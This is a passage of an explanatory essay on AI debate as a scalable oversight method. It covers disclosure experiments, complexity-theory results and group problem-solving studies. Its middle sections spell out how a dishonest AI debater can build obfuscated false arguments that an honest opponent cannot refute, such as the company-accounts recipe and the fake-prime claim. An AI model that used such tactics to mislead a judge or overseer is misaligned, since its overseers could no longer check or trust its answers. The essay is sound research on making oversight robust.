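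Scepticism can't fully make up for a limit on how much evidence can be shown. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this with 414 students in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in a yellow urn the percentages were reversed. In half of the treatments the sender could show up to three balls to a receiver, who knew how many the sender had to choose from. The sender earned more when the receiver thought red more likely.

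If both sides play ideally, the correlation between the receiver's guess and the truth should be 0.70 when the sender has three balls, 0.85 with ten and 0.24 with fifty. It drops at fifty because a sender with that many balls can usually find three As whatever the colour of the urn. In the experiment, most senders picked the most favourable balls. Receivers were more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but their guesses were still too favourable to the sender in every treatment.

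An opponent would help the judge little here if it could show only three balls of its own. Fifty draws from a red urn contain about five Ds on average, so an opponent arguing for yellow could find three Ds about nine times in ten. The judge would then usually see three As and three Ds, whichever urn the balls came from.

Competition may even make people less careful. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports a buying and selling experiment in which competing sellers disclosed more, but buyers became more naive, which cancelled out the benefit. Describing the situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved.

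### Shifting the burden of proof

The rules of a debate can help in some ways that scepticism can't. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the best rules for a debate limited to two arguments. In their model, each of five facts supports one of two sides, and the listener wants to choose the side that at least three of them support. Debaters can't lie, and each may raise only facts in its own favour.

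There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If one debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable facts, the listener is wrong in ten of them. If the two favourable facts must be either two of the first three or the last two together, the listener is wrong in four. Under the best rule for two debaters who speak at the same time, the listener is wrong in five on average. Under the best rule for one debater who speaks and another who replies, the listener is wrong in three.

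Under that best rule, some replies defeat an argument and others don't, even though all five facts are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein think people already judge replies in this way. They asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half chose Manila as the best reply, over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Replying with a distant city sounds like an admission that Manila doesn't support the claim, so the listener learns something about Manila as well.

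However, the best rule is too arbitrary for anyone to use in conversation. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule based only on whether a city is in the Far East makes seven mistakes, more than a good rule makes with a single speaker.

They also describe a much simpler debate that makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three facts that it says are in its favour, and the second wins only by showing that one of them isn't. A first debater that has three favourable facts can list them without being refuted, while any list from one that doesn't will contain a false entry that the second debater can expose. This debate needs at most one proof, while the best rule with two proven arguments still makes three mistakes.

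The first debater may now claim something without proving it, and the burden of proof falls on the challenger. "These three facts all favour me" is an "all" claim, which one counterexample refutes. The same rule settles the fire-door debate in one move. Alice says every door opens, and Bob has to name one that doesn't. The burden for a "some" claim should fall on the person making it, so someone who says the program has a bug has to point to it.

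Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little for a judge to reach the right conclusion, even when the judge knows only that the speakers want different things. This is because one speaker will want to correct any wrong conclusion. As Glazer and Rubinstein summarise the result, the judge can believe a party unless the opponent refutes its claim. This rule is less demanding for the judge than the scepticism in Milgrom and Roberts's model, but somebody still has to be able to refute each claim that would mislead the judge.

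Kovařík and Carey thought that such high-level claims were probably critical to the success of debate, and left them out of feature debate only to keep the model simple. These claims also solve the problem of the light switches. Suppose there are 1,024 switches, and Alice says that an odd number are up. She must then say whether the number is odd or even in each half of the row. If her overall claim is false, at least one of these two claims is false or together they contradict it. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice divides it again, and after ten divisions they are arguing about one switch, which the judge can look at.

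The same approach would help in the example with nine weaker reasons. Alice could list all nine with their strengths, and the judge could accept the total unless Bob successfully challenged an entry. This works only if the strengths are clear enough to check, and small exaggerations spread over many entries would still be hard to punish.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that when debaters can make claims like these, the judge needs to read very little. For any question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the debate that the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of *s* simple logical steps can compute the answer, log *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million steps. In feature debate, by contrast, a question that depends on a million facts may need a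 million rounds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also treats human judgment as scarce, and looks for protocols that solve broad classes of problems with only a few human judgments.

These savings depend on the honest debater knowing which claim to dispute. In the switch game, Bob has to know which half of the row Alice miscounted. That is easy with 1,024 switches, but finding the false claim may be impossible when checking a claim takes more computation than either debater can do.

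## When the flaw in a false argument is too costly to find

Premise 2 is that an opponent can find the flaw in a false argument with reasonable effort. The best-known theorem about debate assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address how much computation finding the flaw takes.

### A weak judge and all-powerful debaters

For this theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. For a question 100 symbols long, the square is 10,000, while exponential growth could give 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.

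Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a debater can give the judge a solution to check, such as a completed timetable, the judge can also answer the questions in the class NP. If two debaters take turns and both play perfectly, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

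The proof relies on an older result that every question in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether the first player can force a win in some game with a polynomial number of moves and a final position that is easy to score. The debaters play that game and the judge scores the final position. Alice can force a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170, and that 95 of them are below 500. The 95 is correct, so she must also claim that there are 75 primes between 500 and 1,000, where there are only 73. Bob disputes that claim, and they keep halving the disputed range, as with the light switches, until they are arguing about whether a single number is prime.

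If the numbers go up to 300 binary digits, the debate needs only about 300 divisions. But Bob has to know the right count for each half, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need billions of times the age of the universe to finish. Irving and colleagues described the theorem only as an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped that trained debaters would know enough shortcuts to find the flaws that matter.

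### Obfuscated arguments

Debates between people soon cast doubt on that hope. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had tightened their rules against evasion and vague wording, but a dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, like the one about the two water pipes. Both sides knew such an argument was wrong somewhere. In 2020 the researchers reported that, as far as they could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying.

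They also gave a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that a company's accounts are sound. Bob knows they aren't, because they don't match the bank balance. Alice picks a statement that seems about 50% likely and that neither of them can check quickly, such as "the stock count was right". She then makes two claims:

1. The stock count was right.
2. Either the stock count was wrong or the accounts are sound.

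Together, these two claims imply that the accounts are sound. They aren't, so exactly one of the claims is false. It is the first if the count was wrong, and otherwise the second. Bob can't tell which without recounting the stock. Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using a new toss-up each time. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and only one is false.

Prime numbers give a cleaner example. If *p* is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. The calculation shows this without finding the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. More refined tests of this kind work quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

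Alice can therefore take the product of two large secret primes and claim that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the test and knows that she is wrong, but he would have to find a factor to say which range she is wrong about.

A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, since nobody who knew a number was prime would need to argue for it that way. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to recognise, because the honest arguments in those debates were also long and depended on many steps all being right. An expert might sense that the dishonest argument was a strange way to approach the problem, but that sense comes from having solved hundreds of physics problems and is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't.

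The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who accepts long arguments in which nobody has found a mistake will therefore accept obfuscated false ones, while a judge who rejects them will also reject sound ones because of vague doubts.

### One false step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps that all look alike, and one is false. An opponent who challenges a step at random finds the false one 1% of the time, so *p* in the accuracy formula given earlier is 0.01. Even a judge who accepts 90% of real flaws and only 10% of spurious objections is then right 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The opponent would need 69 separate debates, each with a random challenge, to have an even chance of finding the false step at least once.

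Assessing how plausible each step is doesn't help the judge much either. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 90% confident in the conclusion, the judge would need each step to be about 99.9% likely.

The steps may not be independent, though. If they all depend on the same doubtful measurement, they may either all be true or all be false, and the chance that all are true could be as high as 99%. In an obfuscated argument with exactly one false step in an unknown place, each step is also 99% likely, but the chance that all are true is zero. So if a judge knows only that each step is 99% likely, the chance that the whole argument is true could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

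### Writing out the whole argument

One fix is to make Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob then points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this keeps the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

An honest Bob can check the steps one at a time, which takes him little longer than it would take to produce them. He can do this even if Alice has unlimited computing power, because she has to write out the false step. To argue this way that a 600-digit number is prime, she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which she has no room to do.

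The judge's work barely grows with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same method in *Debate is efficient with your time* to get the figure of about 23 bits for a million logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob names one step, which takes 20 bits because there are a million to choose from. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, the step's result and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows. The judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least about log *n* bits, and choosing which bits to read at random saves almost nothing.

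This theorem counts only what the judge reads, though Alice may have to write a million results and the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake checking a step. That is reasonable for a step like "yes and no make no", but less so for one like "this study has no serious flaw". If a judge would misjudge 5% of such steps, an argument with a million of them contains 50,000 that the judge would get wrong. A dishonest Bob needs only one correct step that the judge will wrongly reject. Asking the judge again doesn't help if the error is systematic.

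The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues addresses the milder problem that people may disagree about a step. One of its examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

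The number of people the judge must ask depends on how much small shifts in opinion affect the final answer. Let *K* be the largest change in the probability of a final "yes", divided by the largest change in the probability of a "yes" on any single judgment. The number of people grows with *K*², however long the argument is. If *K* is 10, the judge needs 100 times as many people as if *K* is 1. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol requires millions of opinions on the disputed step, so the result describes how the number grows but doesn't provide a practical method. The researchers checked a version of this theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. They left open whether debate can work with a judge who is simply wrong on some questions.

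The main drawback of this repair is the length of the written argument. In code review, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of her program works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. Some AI knowledge may be much harder to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. An explanation that a person could check might be about as long as the training data.

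Expanding only the disputed step makes an argument much shorter, but it can make obfuscated arguments possible again. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps that another AI can follow, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes the short version and then expands only the step that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But if neither of them can tell whether the steps in the short version are true, Bob doesn't know which one to dispute.

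The same essay considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims to have answered. In the example with the secret primes, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. Since he knows the factors, he can expose a false answer. But this requires a test question that Bob knows the answer to and Alice can't distinguish from a real one, and for some kinds of problem, writing such a question is as hard as solving the original. Alice could also say that she doesn't know.

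### Prover-estimator debate

Another repair is to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which he only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the corrected version:

1. Alice (the prover) answers the question, and Bob (the estimator) gives a probability that the answer is yes.
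2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach something the judge can check directly.

In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his previous one and she correctly predicted the direction of the difference. She loses points if she got the direction wrong. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Later rounds count for more.

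Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent because he is certain that one of the ten is false. Alice has to say where he is wrong. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that it is true and loses 0.9 the one time it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

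In the code review example, Bob no longer has to find the bug in a tangled program. He can say that it probably has one, and Alice has to supply tests that make his doubts unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about this game. The first, completeness, is that an honest Alice can earn at least a certain minimum on average, whatever Bob does. She needs a way to break the question into subclaims that she can answer herself, and the breakdown must be stable in a sense explained below. If Bob lies about the main question, he must eventually switch to telling the truth or face the judge's answer. Alice gains from the inconsistency, and because later rounds count for more, this gain outweighs her earlier losses.

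The second guarantee, soundness, limits the reward a dishonest Alice can get. Whatever strategy she adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average reward from rising much above the honest minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right on 60% of questions, she gets little more than 60% of that minimum. This limit holds even if her arguments are obfuscated or unstable, but only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

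Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but how much more doesn't depend on how hard the flaw is to find. The extra computation rises steeply with the number of subclaims, because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false. The bound in the proof includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q* for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also doesn't show how to train Bob. It constructs his strategy with a procedure that requires the right answers, so it shows only that a good enough strategy exists.

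Training Bob may be hard in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the game with questions about long passages, using a stronger model in place of the judge. Bob's probabilities stayed erratic, and Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and how such models learn more than they blame model size, but their experiment can't separate the two because every model they trained was small. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments.

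### Stable and unstable arguments

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on her argument being stable. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most did. About a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten subclaims that all have to be true, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

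Now suppose Alice is honest and defends a true conclusion with ten true subclaims, all necessary. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, as he did when she was lying. Alice can pick any subclaim and show that it is true, but this only shows that Bob was wrong by 10 percentage points. If that subclaim also depends on ten others, he can use the same trick and be wrong by only 1 point in the next round.

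The rules make each round worth ρ times as much as the one before, with ρ fixed in advance. If ρ is 4, the stakes rise fourfold each round while Bob's errors shrink tenfold, so Alice can lose even though she is right. With the drug studies, Bob would have to understate each favourable study by 25 points to deny the conclusion, so his errors can't shrink faster than the stakes rise.

A correct argument can therefore fail because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject both, which is safe but gives up some true answers. Alice can still win if she finds another, stable argument for the same conclusion.

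Setting ρ to 10 would let the ten-part argument through, but training would then take about as many debates as under the older rules. Under those rules, Bob picks a subclaim at random, so finding one false claim after five rounds of ten subclaims takes about 100,000 debates. With prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and about 100,000 if ρ is 10.

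The definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem. The earlier version limited how far Bob could change a subclaim's conditional probability, which is its probability given the answers to other subclaims. The July 2026 version instead limits changes in its marginal probability, which is its probability taken alone. Suppose Bob gives each of ten true subclaims a 90% chance but is sure that one of them is false. He is off by only 10 points on each one taken alone, but if the other nine are true, he gives the tenth no chance at all. The earlier definition didn't cover this case, although the rules allow Bob to spread his doubt this way. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and have since joined the paper as authors.

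Mathematical proofs are usually unstable in this sense, because one false step can invalidate them. Conclusions drawn from many separate pieces of evidence are more likely to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. It is unclear how many important questions fit neatly into either group.

An opponent may not be necessary if a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion. Cryptographers have long had methods that let a single untrusted system convince a much weaker checker that it did a long calculation correctly. These methods need an exact mathematical description of the calculation, which nobody has for human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends them to calculations that consult human judges, as long as the final answer stays the same when a small fraction of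 the judgments change.

The checker can then rely on spot checks. If a liar has to falsify more than 5% of the judgments to change the answer, 60 random checks will catch at least one false judgment about 95% of the time. The full method also has to check that the system asked the judges the right questions. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method with a single system can work in general for calculations where every judgment matters, because the checker would have to verify every judgment.

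## Group problem-solving and the conditions for a correct member to convince the rest

The fourth premise of the case for debate is that the judge accepts real flaws and rejects spurious objections. Some of the best evidence that people can do this comes from experiments on small groups solving problems together. On some problems, one person with the right answer usually convinces the others, even when four people start with wrong answers.

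### How many correct members a group needs

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from intellective to judgmental. Intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, have a demonstrably correct answer. In judgmental tasks, such as choosing the best of several paintings, the group can only try to agree. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, put jury decisions near the judgmental end. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but jurors can rarely prove which to each other.

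Laughlin compared real groups with simple rules for turning the members' answers into a group answer:

- *Truth wins*: one correct member is enough.
- *Truth-supported wins*: a correct member needs at least one other who also has the right answer.
- *Majority wins*: the group adopts the answer that most members favour.

Lorge and Solomon (1955) worked out how often a group should succeed if one correct member is enough. Suppose each person has a probability *p* of solving the problem alone, independently of the others. All *n* members then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

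chance that the group is right = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one person in ten can solve a problem, the chance that a group of five includes at least one solver is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. "Truth-supported wins" requires at least two solvers. The chance of exactly one is 33%, so the chance of two or more is 8%.

| Solve it alone | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
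| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 70% | over 99% | 97% | 84% |

The rules make very different predictions for hard problems. On easy problems, most groups have several correct members, so it is difficult to tell which rule a group is following.

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) proposed that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer correct members a group needs to reach it, as Massolo and Traversi (2025) recount in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*. Laughlin and Ellis's results for groups of adults working on mathematical problems fit the "truth wins" model, in which one correct member is enough. On vocabulary and general-knowledge questions, Laughlin's groups usually needed two. Someone who knows an obscure word can't prove what it means without a dictionary, but a second person who knows it can confirm the meaning. On tasks that called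 for judgment, the majority usually prevailed.

An honest debater has no second person to confirm what it says, so on questions like the vocabulary ones, the judge has to confirm it from its own knowledge. A judge that knows too little can only guess.

Groups may also be better at rejecting errors than at recognising the truth. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked people to infer rules from examples. Groups of four found correct rules about as often as the second-best of four people working alone, but they matched the best of the four at rejecting implausible rules. This makes sense because a rule is a claim about all cases, so one counterexample refutes it. The result mildly supports Irving and colleagues' slogan about refuting lies.

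### When groups do better than their best member

The best-known success for groups is on the selection task, a logic puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose the E and the 4, but the answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could break it.

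Moshman and Geil (1998) gave this task to students alone and in groups of five or six. About 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 75% of groups. At that individual rate, truth wins predicts that 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six will succeed. The predicted rate doesn't reach 75% until groups have 15 members.

This excess suggests that discussion led some groups to an answer that none of their members had at the start. For example, one member might notice that the 4 is irrelevant and another that the 7 matters.

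But the size of the excess depends heavily on what share of people can solve the task alone. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) puts that share at 10% to 20% for people like those in Moshman and Geil's groups. At 20%, the truth-wins model predicts a success rate of 67% to 74%, and the excess almost disappears. The results are still good evidence that majorities didn't decide the groups' answers, because majority rule predicts a success rate of at most 6%.

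AI debate would gain little from a group's ability to find new answers, because the judge chooses between two answers that the debaters gave at the start. If both answers are wrong and each debater exposes the other's mistake, the judge still has to pick one.

Groups of AI agents can also end up more accurate than any of their members were at first. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), language models arranged in a ring reconsidered a multiple-choice question after seeing a neighbour's answer. They sometimes ended up giving the right answer a higher probability than any of them had at the start. Each model also saw its own earlier answer and had another chance to think, so seeing a neighbour's answer may not explain all of the improvement.

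Lorge and Solomon's formula assumes that members make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for AI systems. If five copies of a model always make the same mistakes, the chance that at least one is right stays at 10% instead of rising to 41%. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reports that agents built on the same base model agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. With the right answers to just twenty questions, the researchers did better by choosing the best single agent than by using any method they tested for combining the agents' answers. Since debaters are normally copies of one model, they may share a false belief, and then neither will attack it.

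### A lone correct member often loses

Massolo and Traversi's experiments favour truth less than their conclusion suggests. They asked 115 psychology students in Argentina whether eight short arguments were logically valid. The students answered alone and then in 24 groups of four or five, and average accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. Massolo and Traversi concluded that "truth wins" described the groups best because it fitted 151 of the 192 group answers.

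Their figures imply that at least one member was right beforehand in 191 of those 192 cases. If a correct member always convinced the rest, the groups would have made almost no mistakes, but they made 42.

The most important cases are those in which exactly one member was right. There seem to have been eleven, and the group answered correctly in only three. The "truth-supported wins" model correctly predicts the eight failures, but the published count appears to leave them out of its correct predictions. With them included, it fits 156 answers, five more than the "truth wins" model.

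Six of the eight failures involved an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. An argument of this kind is "All robins are birds, and some birds can fly, so some robins can fly." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, as replacing robins with penguins shows. Someone who already believes the conclusion has little reason to try the substitution.

Eleven cases are too few to settle much. The students also had only two options, and when working alone they were right about invalid arguments with believable conclusions 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Some of the lone correct members had probably guessed, so they couldn't explain the answer to the others. Still, the result shows how premise 4 could fail even for pure logic, because a judge who likes a conclusion may not see that the argument for it is flawed.

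Massolo and Traversi then gave 111 students arguments with the same logical forms, but about abortion, which 92% of the students supported. Groups again did better than individuals (77% against 67%), but this time majority rule best fitted the groups' answers. The right answers were no harder to prove than before. People may have been less willing to treat the question as one of logic.

### The four conditions applied to a weak judge

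Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

1. The group shares a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. It has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
4. The correct member has the ability, motivation and time to show that it is right.

A judge and two stronger AI debaters can share a system of reasoning when the dispute is about arithmetic, a logical step or the result of running a program. They share less when they have to decide whether an experiment supports a theory, because experts disagree about how to weigh that kind of evidence. A judge may then accept every fact a debater presents without agreeing that the facts are enough to support the debater's conclusion.

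A judge who can't see the evidence has a harder time getting enough information, since it has to come from debaters who may lie. Groups of AI agents cope badly with false information. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents tried to recover the facts of a case by talking to each other. A majority reached the truth in 72.5% of the 360 runs without misinformation, but in only 14.2% of the 360 runs with it. In the runs with misinformation, the main effect of discussion was to move agents from uncertainty to agreement on a false answer. Debate rules therefore need to let the judge check some evidence directly, such as a quotation or a line of code.

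*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people recognise right answers to problems they have failed to solve. In one kind of puzzle, people had to draw a round trip that visited every point in a network exactly once. In the other, two players took turns moving through a network without revisiting a point, and whoever got stuck lost. People had to find a first move that guaranteed a win.

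More than 80% of participants failed the hard version of each puzzle. Of those who failed to find the round trip, 88% accepted a correct one when they saw it and 94% rejected a wrong one. Of those who failed at the game, only 36% accepted a correct move and 45% rejected a wrong one. If right and wrong proposals were equally common, these participants would judge 91% of them correctly for the round trip and about 40% for the game, which is worse than chance.

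The difference comes from how much work it takes to check an answer. Anyone can check a round trip by tracing it with a finger, but checking a winning move means considering every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. The round-trip problem is in the class NP and the game is in PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues proved a debate can decide.

The participants saw proposed moves without any argument for them. In a debate, Alice and Bob would play the game out, and the judge would only have to see who got stuck. But if Bob is the better player, he may win even though Alice's first move was correct.

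Adding more judges wouldn't solve the problem. Amir and colleagues simulated groups that decided by majority, using the acceptance rates they had measured. Larger groups were more likely to include someone who had solved the game, but beyond twelve members they did worse, because the average member was more likely to judge a proposed move wrongly than correctly.

The rules of debate give the correct side a motive to explain itself, which members of ordinary groups sometimes lack. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that correct minorities were more likely than correct majorities to show others how to solve a problem. A correct majority can get its way without explaining anything, but an honest debater can't outvote its opponent.

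The honest side is less certain to have enough time and ability, because it may run out of turns or know the answer only through a rule of thumb it can't explain.

Debate also changes the motives of the side that is wrong. Students solving a puzzle together usually want the right answer, so someone who notices their mistake has good reason to give up the answer. A debater that gains only by winning will keep defending a false answer after noticing the mistake. The group experiments therefore show how well truth persuades people who are sincerely wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how well it persuades a judge hearing from a skilled advocate who never gives in. The judge, though, has no earlier answer of its own to defend.

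A good demonstration can make up for a large difference in knowledge. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman compressed a piece of the rubber used in its booster seals and put it in iced water. It stayed compressed, so everyone in the room could see that a cold seal might leave a gap. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, recounts this example from Nate Meikle, who has studied demonstrability in workplace teams.

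Meikle and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure how far a team meets the four conditions. They wrote 42 statements, such as "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do". About 200 people rated how well each statement matched the conditions, and the researchers kept the best twelve. About 200 other people then used those twelve to rate a team they had worked in.

A manager could use the questionnaire to see whether, for example, a team lacks information or ignores its junior members. But it measures what members think of their team, so members misled by a confident colleague may also report that the team recognised the right answer.

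### Confidence without correctness

Confident people are often right, which makes it hard to tell whether a group is following the better argument or the more confident speaker. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), in *The social influence of confidence in group decision making*, separated the two by examining pairs whose more confident member was wrong. On easy mathematical problems, 7 of these 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer.

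Some of the less confident partners in those seven pairs may also have been wrong, in which case there was no correct answer to defend. However, Zarnoth and Sniezek found that confidence predicted influence better on intellective tasks than on judgmental ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if proof made confidence unnecessary.

Aramovich and Larson found that members with correct answers tended to be more confident, but that confidence affected people's preferences during discussion more than correctness did. A lone member who had the right answer but little confidence in it often didn't mention it. Trouche and colleagues, by contrast, found that correct members nearly always convinced their group, even when someone else was more confident. They chose problems that people rarely answer correctly without understanding why the answer is right.

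Debate rules require both sides to speak, so the right answer can't be lost because the debater who holds it is too shy to give it. But a model can sound equally sure of true and false claims, so a judge who has learned from ordinary life that confident people tend to be right may trust a false answer because it is stated confidently.

In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had small groups judge politically relevant statements as true or false. Communication made groups more accurate when individuals tended to be wrong, but less accurate when they tended to be right.

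Friedkin and Bullo (2017), in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, tried to explain such mixed results with a mathematical model of influence. In a simplified version, each person repeatedly updates their view as follows:

new view = *a* × (weighted average of other people's views) + (1 − *a*) × own starting view.

Here *a* is how open the person is to influence, from 0 for someone who never changes their view to 1 for someone who keeps nothing of their starting view. The weights measure how much the person attends to each of the others.

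Suppose two people discuss a true claim. One starts out certain that it is true (a view of 1) and the other certain that it is false (a view of 0). If the correct person's openness is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8, their views settle at 0.95 and 0.76, so both mostly believe the claim. If they swap levels of openness, their views settle at 0.24 and 0.05, so both mostly disbelieve it.

The equation does not depend on which view is true. In this model, the correct view prevails when people who know the answer are harder to sway, or when others give them more attention. In *The Dynamics of Opinion* (Medina, 2017), Friedkin says that people who know a topic well are unlikely to be swayed, which helps the truth. He adds that someone can be charismatic but ignorant, and that charisma or authority may outweigh expertise.

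Debate removes one of these advantages, because the debater with the false answer is as hard to move as the one with the true answer. A judge that starts undecided, at 0.5, and pays both debaters equal attention stays at 0.5 however open it is. If its openness is 0.8 and it gives the honest debater three-quarters of its attention, it moves to 0.7. The judge therefore needs a reason to trust one side more, and a good reason would be that this side's arguments survive attack.

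AI judges may defer to whoever seems to be an expert. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which AI agents abandoned correct reasoning because a capable peer or a supposed expert disagreed. It also cites a finding that majority voting accounts for most of the reported gains from having several AI agents discuss a question, and that discussion alone does not make them more likely to be right. Those agents mostly revise their answers together instead of competing for a judge's verdict, so the finding is only indirect evidence about debate.

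## The argumentative theory of reasoning

Students solved the selection task far more often in groups than alone, although nobody had taught the groups any logic. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed a theory that would explain this. They argued that people reason badly alone because reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and assessing their reasons. If they are right, people should be better at judging arguments than at thinking up balanced ones, which would support premise 4 of the case for debate.

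Mercier and Sperber developed the theory in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017). Boyd (2018) began an interview with them about the book with the puzzle behind it: people have often regarded reason as a superpower, yet fifty years of experiments have found that they use it badly, and "the idea of a failed superpower makes little sense".

### Why listeners want reasons

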